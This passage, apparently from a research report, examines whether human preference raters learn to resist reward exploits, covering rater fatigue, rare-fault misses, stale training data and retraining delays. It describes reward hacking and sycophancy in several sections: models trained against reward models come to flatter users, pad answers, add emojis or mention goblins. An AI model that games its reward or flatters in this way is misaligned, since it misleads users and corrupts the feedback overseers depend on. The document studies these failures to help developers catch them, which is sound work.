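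These results don't prove that correction backfires. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so Hydari and colleagues could not compare them with people who clicked and saw nothing. The statistical adjustments may also have missed a lasting weakness for urgent messages in some employees, which would make them click again when another urgent message arrived. But the results make it harder to assume that someone who has just learned of a mistake will recognize it the next time.

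Preference raters have some advantages over these employees. Judging answers is a rater's job, while checking email for fraud distracts employees from theirs. Raters also see two answers side by side, and they may pay more attention to a reviewer's comment on their work than employees pay to a web page that appears after a click. The phishing results are therefore a poor guide to how much a rater would learn from a good explanation, though they are more useful as a warning about brief, standardized corrections that people have little reason to read.

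Even training that works may need repeating. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, people scored better on security quizzes right after training, but four or five months later they scored no better than they had before it. In one study, the benefit was gone after a month. A rater who is corrected on an exploit twice in 12 weeks gets a correction every six weeks on average. If lessons about exploits fade as quickly as in that study, the rater could lose the benefit of the first correction before the second arrives.

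## Fatigue, habit and selection among long-serving raters

A rater who stays for years could receive enough corrections to make up for the lessons they forget. But over that time the rater may also tire of the work, find shortcuts and settle into habits, each of which would affect their resistance to exploits differently.

Tiredness within a session passes. A rater who knows that a confident tone can hide mistakes may stop checking confident answers late in a shift and resume the next morning. A decline over months would do more damage, because a night's sleep would not reverse it and the most experienced raters would produce the worst data. A rater who satisfices, doing just enough to get the work accepted, may be able to spot an invented statistic but won't look for one unless somebody is likely to check. A rater who habitually opens every cited source will keep catching false citations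 with little effort, while one who habitually picks the better-organized answer may keep doing so even after a correction.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) offers a simple model of a rater who takes care over some comparisons and guesses on the rest:

chance of choosing the better answer = careful share × accuracy when careful + remaining share × 50%

Suppose a rater has adapted and, when careful, chooses the sound answer over one with the exploit 80% of the time. If the rater is careful with only half of the comparisons and guesses at random on the rest, the figure drops to 65%. But hurried raters probably do worse than chance, because they go by what they can see at a glance, which is what a surface exploit improves. If this rater picks the sound answer only 30% of the time when hurrying, the overall figure is 55%, and little of the adaptation reaches the reward model.

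### Nine million image annotations

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analyzed about nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk to find out whether workers get worse over weeks and months. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. On each task, the busiest 20% did about 90% of the work. The busiest 1% of those describing images each worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days.

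The researchers followed everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks of a given kind.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The typical worker's accuracy moved by only about three percentage points in either direction, so the steady averages aren't the result of large gains and losses cancelling out. But the time workers took for one check fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

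The workers' writing also became slightly more repetitive. About 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions were clearly satisficing, using stock sentences that would suit almost any picture. Because the sentences were still true, measuring accuracy alone would not have identified these workers.

Quality could have stayed steady because everyone had found the lowest standard that would get them paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 workers check whether simple image descriptions were correct, such as one saying that some zebras had stripes. Each task contained 58 descriptions, including three with known answers. The researchers scored workers on the last 30 known-answer descriptions they had checked and generally rejected work when the score fell below a threshold, which they set at random to 96% or 70%. Some workers could see their score and the threshold,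 while others learned only whether the researchers had accepted their work.

Workers with the lenient threshold averaged 93–94% accuracy even though they could have relaxed, compared with 94–95% for those with the strict one. Neither the threshold nor showing workers their score had a significant effect on accuracy, but both affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers with a strict, visible threshold, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it, while almost everyone with a lenient, visible threshold carried on.

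Some of those who left were probably unlucky. The strict threshold allowed one mistake in 30, and the median worker in a pilot study was 95.5% accurate. Someone with that accuracy would make at least two mistakes in about 39% of runs of 30.

Months of repetitive work need not wear people down. One reason may be that workers on Mechanical Turk can stop whenever they feel tired, which a rater with a quota can't. Unfortunately, practice made people faster but not noticeably more accurate. Many improved briefly at the start and then stayed the same. Among people who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

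If preference raters are like the workers in the experiment, one who falls for confident answers in the first week will probably still do so months later. A company would gain more from choosing its raters carefully than from waiting for them to learn. But the experiment doesn't show that explaining mistakes to raters fails, because the workers saw at most a score and never had a mistake corrected.

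### From zebras to chatbot answers

Hata and colleagues' workers needed a few seconds and no special knowledge to check a description, whereas WebGPT's raters needed about ten minutes for a comparison. Also, nobody was adjusting the zebra pictures to fool the workers. A worker with fixed habits will keep the same accuracy on a fixed task, but a model in training changes its answers in response to what raters approve, so the same habits could produce worse judgments with every training round.

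The measure of accuracy is also a problem, because for the large datasets the researchers counted an annotation as correct if most of the workers who judged it agreed. They checked 1,000 of these verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.2%, so the method suits image tasks. But if an exploit fooled most raters, someone who learned to resist it would appear to be getting worse. *Annotating the Annotators* (D'Auria, Moro and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who labeled persuasion techniques, found that agreement alone was an inadequate measure of correctness.

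Raters can also learn to resist a rare exploit without much change in their overall accuracy. If an exploit appears in 2% of comparisons and a rater's false approvals of it fall from 60% to 30%, the rater's overall accuracy rises by just 0.6 percentage points, much less than the three-point change in the typical worker's accuracy. Hata and colleagues' results make general improvement with practice look unlikely, but they don't rule out that some workers learned to avoid a particular uncommon mistake.

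A more recent experiment used material closer to what raters see. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labeled manipulation techniques, including flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. The second time, they were faster (5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6) and more certain of their answers. Their agreement with one another barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose slightly more among the psychologists and communication experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and not at all among the others.

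Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators became more competent. When they gave a language model 30 labeled dialogues as examples, it predicted the labels on the other dialogues slightly better with the later labels than with the earlier ones (a similarity of 0.536 against 0.521). But the same annotators had also supplied the target labels, so they may just have settled into common habits. Because there were no known right answers, the experiment is better evidence of growing confidence than of growing skill. A rater who gained confidence without skill might check less, which would be harmful.

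### Changes within a session

Stable averages over months can hide lapses that last an hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labeled 200 images in one sitting, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another was nearly perfect for most of the session but declined in the second half and then partly recovered. That person passed eight of ten attention checks. The researchers chose these two examples because the raters' accuracy changed, so they show that lapses happen but not how often.

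There is less evidence from text, and most of it comes from very small groups. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over seven batches, their agreement fell from 92 to 60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. The students also sped up, but mostly before agreement fell.

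Fatigue is only one explanation for the decline in agreement. Agreement was nearly perfect (98) when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of one another, and much lower (65) when more than a day separated them. The later batches overlapped with exam season, which spread the work out. The students could not see each other's labels, but they may have discussed tweets they were labeling at the same time. If so, the early agreement was inflated, and part of the decline came from the students starting to work separately.

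Studies in which people compare texts are also inconclusive. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), three of seven people who compared pairs of stories reported fatigue. One thought it would have changed their judgments and two answered "maybe", though the group's pace stayed steady. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), which had only five annotators per method, reports that annotation quality declined over long sessions of side-by-side comparisons, but less with the paper's own labeling method.

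Repetition doesn't necessarily make people more or less tolerant of a stylistic habit. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether contrasts such as "rather than" were annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" verdicts stayed flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's jumped between two batches labeled on different days but stayed flat within each. If raters react to padding the same way, a long shift would neither teach them to dislike it nor make them stop noticing it, but two people are far too few to establish this.

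*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, found that the order of items also affects judgments. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) felt that a run of highly subjective texts led them to score the next ones as more objective. Similarly, a rater who has just read five gushing answers might find a mildly flattering one restrained. Which answer appears first within a comparison seems to matter less. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated comparisons with the answers swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found only a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions.

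### Why people miss rare faults

Even an alert person misses more faults when faults are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Miss rates can rise from 10% to 30–40% when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rare targets mostly appeared in 2–5% of trials, close to the 2% share assumed for exploits in earlier examples.

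When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The average shift in this threshold was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, although smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the published results may exaggerate it. Experience did not clearly protect against the effect, since professional radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as novices.

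This shift could raise a rater's accuracy score. In an invented example, a rater decides whether each of 1,000 answers contains a hidden error, and 20 do.

| | Errors caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally willing to say yes or no | 18 | 104 | 89.4% |
| Demands more evidence before reporting an error | 13 | 20 | 97.3% |

The rater recognizes errors equally well in both rows. Becoming more reluctant to report them makes the rater miss about a third of the errors instead of a tenth, but raise far fewer false alarms. One GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy requirement, under which only the more reluctant rater would keep the job.

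Feedback after every trial was associated with an even larger shift. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who are repeatedly told there was nothing to find become more reluctant to report anything. In the Czech experiment, feedback helped people recognize AI text, but every pair contained an AI passage. When an exploit is rare, raters may learn from feedback on every comparison both what it looks like and that it hardly ever appears.

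Showing people many targets in a short time can counteract this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tested seven remedies. Only one, which inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback into the ordinary work, made people catch more rare targets. People then also raised more false alarms, much like raters who develop blanket distrust. A company that drills its raters on 20 examples of an exploit should therefore also check how they treat good answers afterwards.

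People who get no feedback sometimes make the opposite mistake. When sorting items in experiments, they may broaden a category as clear examples of it become rare. A rater might similarly start calling ordinary answers padded once the worst padding has disappeared. Caruso and colleagues note that visual search experiments haven't reliably produced this effect.

Inattention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. If the same is true of raters, breaks might help them more than further explanation.

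A preference rater has to choose one of the answers, so they can't report that there is nothing to find. The rarity of exploits is therefore most likely to affect whether the rater looks for a problem at all. That matters little for padding but could matter a great deal for invented evidence, since a rater who has checked 50 citations and found them all genuine has some reason not to check the next one.

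### A proposal to look for strain

Long-serving raters might also change for reasons unrelated to the exploits they see. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this in preference raters. Most of what researchers know about strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation and safety labeling.

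If the hypothesis is right, hiring more raters under the same conditions would not solve the problem. In one of the paper's illustrations, strained raters produce 20% of the judgments and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. This raises the overall preference for that answer by three points, for example from 50% to 53%, however many raters there are. Adding raters also provides less new information if colleagues are affected in similar ways. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the judgments provide only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters.

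Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest searching preference data for drift within sessions and over longer periods, then checking whether it follows the share of distressing prompts that raters have recently seen. If preferences stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test needs company records of what each rater saw and chose. Those records would also help researchers study adaptation, because a rater's growing taste for validation could offset their growing resistance to flattery and make it seem that nothing had changed.

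### Raters who contradict themselves

Any test of adaptation compares a rater's earlier and later choices, but raters also change their answers for no lasting reason. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In that dataset, people gave scores at least 15 points apart to 20% of the nearly identical exchanges they rated twice. In a second dataset, on the harmfulness of prompts, one person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Carelessness can't explain all of these inconsistencies, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

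The less consistent half of raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. If the less consistent raters were more likely to leave a project, the group's average harm rating would rise over time even if nobody changed their mind.

These were scores on a 100-point scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to be more consistent when one answer is clearly better. But choices between two answers can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their preference comparisons after three days and favored the same answer as before in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

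Raters may not notice when someone reverses their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They did not object in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. Some may have noticed the switch without mentioning it, and they could no longer see both answers. Still, a rater who is asked why they fell for an exploit may make up a reason on the spot.

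A rater's inconsistency can look like learning. Suppose an exploit fools a rater at random in 60% of encounters, and a company later retests the rater on the comparisons they got wrong. The rater will get about 40% of them right without having learned anything. A fair test would also repeat comparisons that the rater got right the first time and some that don't contain the exploit.

A researcher would need about 40 encounters with the exploit before the change and another 40 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one rater's false approvals from 60% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of comparisons contain the exploit, that takes 4,000 comparisons, or 23 weeks of full-time work at the pace assumed earlier. Of the groups whose workloads were estimated above, only Anthropic's 20 most prolific workers averaged that many comparisons. Researchers could reach 80 encounters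 sooner by planting the exploit in ordinary work, or by pooling results from many raters, as long as the same people take part before and after.

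## Whether a rater's resistance reaches the model before the exploit changes

A rater who learns to resist an exploit changes only their own choices. Those choices affect the model only after the developer retrains the reward model and trains a new version of the model against it, which takes time. Even then, they count only in proportion to the rater's share of the data. If 40 raters contribute equally, one who has adapted supplies 2.5% of the new comparisons.

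By then the new version of the model may favor a different exploit. A rater who recognized the old exploit by its wording could miss the new one, just as Annotator 3's rule for spotting AI text stopped working on o1-Pro.

### Old comparisons outweigh new ones

Suppose a developer has 2,000 old comparisons in which one answer contains an exploit and the other doesn't, and raters preferred the exploit 65% of the time. All the raters then adapt, and from now on they prefer it only 40% of the time. After 500 new comparisons, the pooled rate is

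(0.65 × 2,000 + 0.40 × 500) / 2,500 = 60%

The pooled rate takes 3,000 new comparisons to fall to 50%, because the old rate is 15 points above 50% and the new rate is only 10 points below it.

The 50% mark matters because of how training uses the scores. As Shapira and colleagues show, gentle training makes a behavior more common whenever the reward model scores it higher on average, even if only slightly. They also give a formula for the ideal end point of training. In terms of the penalty β introduced earlier, and if every answer with the exploit scores higher than every answer without it by the same gap, it becomes

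odds of the exploit after training = odds before × e^(gap / β)

The next table applies this to the example, assuming that the answers differ only in the exploit, that 10% of the starting model's answers contain it, and that β is 0.1.

| Comparisons used for the reward model | Pooled preference for the exploit | Answers with the exploit after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 old | 65% | 98% |
| 2,000 old and 500 new | 60% | 86% |
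| 1,000 old and 500 new | 56.7% | 62% |
| 2,000 old and 500 new, with each new one counted four times | 52.5% | 23% |
| 2,000 old and 3,000 new | 50% | 10% |
| 500 new | 40% | 0.2% |

Real training usually stops before this end point, and a different β would change the last column. But the example shows how training can turn a modest preference into behavior that appears in nearly every answer. Raters who have all adapted could make 500 good choices and still find the exploit in most of the next version's answers.

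Discarding the old comparisons solves the problem immediately, but the reward model also loses everything else it learned from them. Counting each new comparison six times would bring the pooled rate to 50% without discarding anything. Either way, the developer needs a reason to trust the recent judgments more. If the raters had become tired rather than better at judging, favoring their recent comparisons would make the reward model worse.

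The effect shrinks quickly if only some raters adapt and the rest still prefer the exploit 65% of the time.

| New comparisons made by adapted raters | Preference for the exploit in new comparisons | Pooled rate after 500 new comparisons | New comparisons needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 3,000 |
| 80% | 45% | 61% | 6,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 62% | No number is enough |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62.5% | No number is enough |
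| 2.5% (one rater in 40) | 64.4% | 64.9% | No number is enough |

When half of the new comparisons come from adapted raters, the reward model still slightly favors the exploit, even with all the old data discarded.

Collecting 3,000 comparisons of this kind could take months. Under the earlier assumptions (six comparisons an hour, 29 hours a week and the exploit in 2% of comparisons), 40 raters would make about 139 such comparisons a week and need nearly 22 weeks to reach 3,000. If the exploit spread to 10% of comparisons, they would need just over four weeks.

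### How often developers retrain

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and chat models roughly once a week for about five weeks, so a rater's new choices could influence the model within days. But this phase added only 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 from earlier phases. The new data made up 19% of the total, almost the same share as the 500 new comparisons in the example. If every rater had adapted just before the weekly updates began, and the exploit had been equally common throughout, the pooled preference would still have been about 60% at the end.

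Developers who buy comparisons from a vendor have less control over timing. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers data in weekly batches for six weeks. The developer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, and usually discards more of the early batches because their quality is lower. If raters adapt early, this removes some of the comparisons they made before adapting. A rater who adapts in the sixth week has hardly any comparisons left to make. Vendors also plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer who discovers an exploit may have to wait for new comparisons.

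*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. In late 2024, Meta retrained the reward model every 25 to 41 days on all the data collected by then.

Their results also show that a reward model can predict annotators' choices much less accurately on later data. The model trained on data up to 23 September correctly predicted 72.5% of choices in the September batch and 57.2% in the October batch. For choices that annotators made while chatting with the model, its accuracy on the October batch was 50.3%, no better than guessing. Adding the October data to its training set raised the two October figures to 72.1% and 64.4%. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines largely the same, so the drop probably reflects changes in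 the conversations and answers more than in the instructions. Even if training on adapted raters' choices had made the September reward model score an exploit lower, it might not have done the same for the October version.

Other companies disclose much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families from five organizations and criticized developers for not disclosing how they collected human feedback for recent releases. Release dates show how often a company updates a model, but not when raters made the comparisons behind an update.

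OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one example of the delay, with dates. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the company noticed in November 2025. It found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4, around March 2026. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did.

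OpenAI doesn't say whether human raters were involved in that reward. If they were, the delay would matter in the same way, because a correction made after training has begun may not take effect until the next model. The company also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. When a developer reuses a model's answers as training examples, a habit can persist after the reward that produced it is gone.

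### What repeated rounds can fix

If each round of training brings out new faults, more rounds might eventually remove most of them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each round, it compared a much smaller chat model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a small reward model on the larger model's choices, then trained the chat model against the small one.

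After one round, strong training made the chat model's answers much worse in the simulated rater's judgment, although the small reward model kept giving them high scores. After four rounds, this collapse no longer happened. The improvements tapered off after about three rounds, and a small gap between the two sets of scores remained whatever the researchers tried. Training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest data or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the chat model from its original version each round was the most reliable approach, because a version that had gone badly wrong was hard to repair.

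The simulated rater never learned anything. The gains came from applying the same judgment to the model's latest answers, so a developer can benefit from fresh comparisons even if its raters never adapt. However, the study treats the simulated rater's verdict as the truth. An exploit that fooled this rater would count as real quality, and further rounds would reinforce it.

For the same reason, the advice to keep all the data may not apply to the example's 2,000 old comparisons. They contain mistakes that the raters would no longer make, whereas Wolf and colleagues' old comparisons were as trustworthy as their new ones. A developer who could identify the 2,000 comparisons might ask adapted raters to judge them again, which would take about 333 hours at ten minutes each. The developer would then not have to choose between keeping the mistakes and losing the data.

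Exploits can also spread between rounds of rating, when raters don't see them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counseling model against a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. Over 200 training steps, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A second model, trained to write fiction, came to use "galactic" in almost every story. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar speeds for models trained on written scoring criteria. Once a model began exploiting a flaw, the exploit's incidence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in almost every run.

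Baldo and colleagues also tried to train the reward model to resist the exploits they had found. They built about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply had none of the known exploits and the rejected reply had at least one, and added these to the original 30,000. The new comparisons made up a third of the data and never favored a known exploit, so few groups of adapted raters could provide such a strong correction.

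As before, training the counseling model against the new reward model first raised and then lowered its score on an outside benchmark, while the reward kept climbing. Most of the exploits were different from the earlier ones. This suggests that the correction worked on the exploits it targeted, but that the model then found other weaknesses. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed little, because the old and new reward models predicted held-out preferences about equally well (78.5% and 78.6%).

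This was one experiment in one field. Language models identified the exploits and scored the benchmark, and the researchers assembled the corrective comparisons automatically instead of collecting them from people. Still, it comes closest to testing what happens when resistance to known exploits reaches the reward model. It suggests that raters who learn to resist exploits one at a time will lag behind new ones. More general skills, such as checking whether the evidence for a claim exists, should remain useful for longer.

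### What a team can learn when a rater does not

A developer doesn't need every rater to learn from personal experience. Once anyone has identified an exploit, the team can describe it in the guidelines, write gold questions about it and stop assigning work to raters who keep falling for it. New raters can then learn about it on their first day. Anthropic had invited its main raters to a Slack channel in 2022 and could have warned them all there at once. If the warning works, nearly all new comparisons will come from raters who resist the exploit, compared with 2.5% if only one rater had adapted.

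The developer can also pick out suitable pairs in advance instead of waiting for the exploit to turn up. If only 2% of comparisons contain the exploit, collecting 3,000 relevant ones from ordinary work takes 25,000 hours of rating. With preselected pairs, it takes only 500 hours, which 40 people could complete in less than half a working week.

Nie and colleagues describe such a correction. The twelfth version of their chatbot used far too many emojis. The reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but people's engagement with it did not improve. The team changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use returned to more moderate levels over the next three versions. The team also began to treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign. Because these changes came at about the same time, nobody can tell how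 much the new guidelines contributed. The goal was also to make the chatbot engaging, so the episode is weak evidence about exploits that make false answers persuasive.

The same team's model kept answering Hindi speakers in English, so the team collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model's preference for English and added examples of failures to the chat model's training data. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

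Developers can also correct the data or the reward statistically. Nie and colleagues filter comparisons by how much the two answers differ in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model has less opportunity to learn a preference for longer answers or more emojis. This suits format biases because a program can count the features involved. However, the filter can also remove comparisons in which an adapted rater voted against the longer answer or the one with more emojis.

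A penalty can fix the feature it targets but make something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty for long answers.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
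| Correct answers to open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages the model from expressing doubt, which takes extra words. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found too little reported evidence to show that any of them removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. They recommend training a model with the correction in place and checking it for length, confidence and flattery together. Raters who learn only to distrust long answers could cause the same problem, since answers that admit uncertainty are often longer.

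### Noticing an exploit and acting on it

Like correcting raters, all of these remedies depend on somebody noticing the exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that earlier defenses usually require developers to know the misleading feature beforehand or apply a one-time repair. *BiasReducer* (2026) similarly describes existing ways of editing a reward model as fixed corrections for a bias someone has already specified.

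Baldo and colleagues automated part of the search. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 recent answers with their reward scores and listed habits that training seemed to be encouraging. Another model then checked every answer for the listed habits, and each one it found lowered the reward. Over the last quarter of training, the counseling model averaged 3.84 on the outside benchmark, compared with 3.39 without the penalties. A system like this can react long before a rater sees the new answers. But it can find a habit only after the habit has appeared in answers, and it may miss a persuasive falsehood that also fools the language model.

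Noticing an exploit isn't always enough, either. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the flattering GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew included, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

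This resembles the pooled-data example, except that OpenAI combined different rewards instead of old and new comparisons. OpenAI doesn't say what its main signal consisted of. If it included the judgments of raters who had learned to resist flattery, the new reward would have diluted their influence even though they were judging as well as before.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were experienced model designers who knew the company's written standards well, so they were better prepared than most raters. But they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted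 those results over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and by Sunday the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Restoring the previous version was far quicker than collecting new comparisons and retraining, but it required a better version to return to.

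OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavior problems block a release even when user data look good. Testers who join later can benefit from those tests without having used the April version. The tests wouldn't have helped with the goblins. OpenAI noticed those about seven months later because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to include them in a check.
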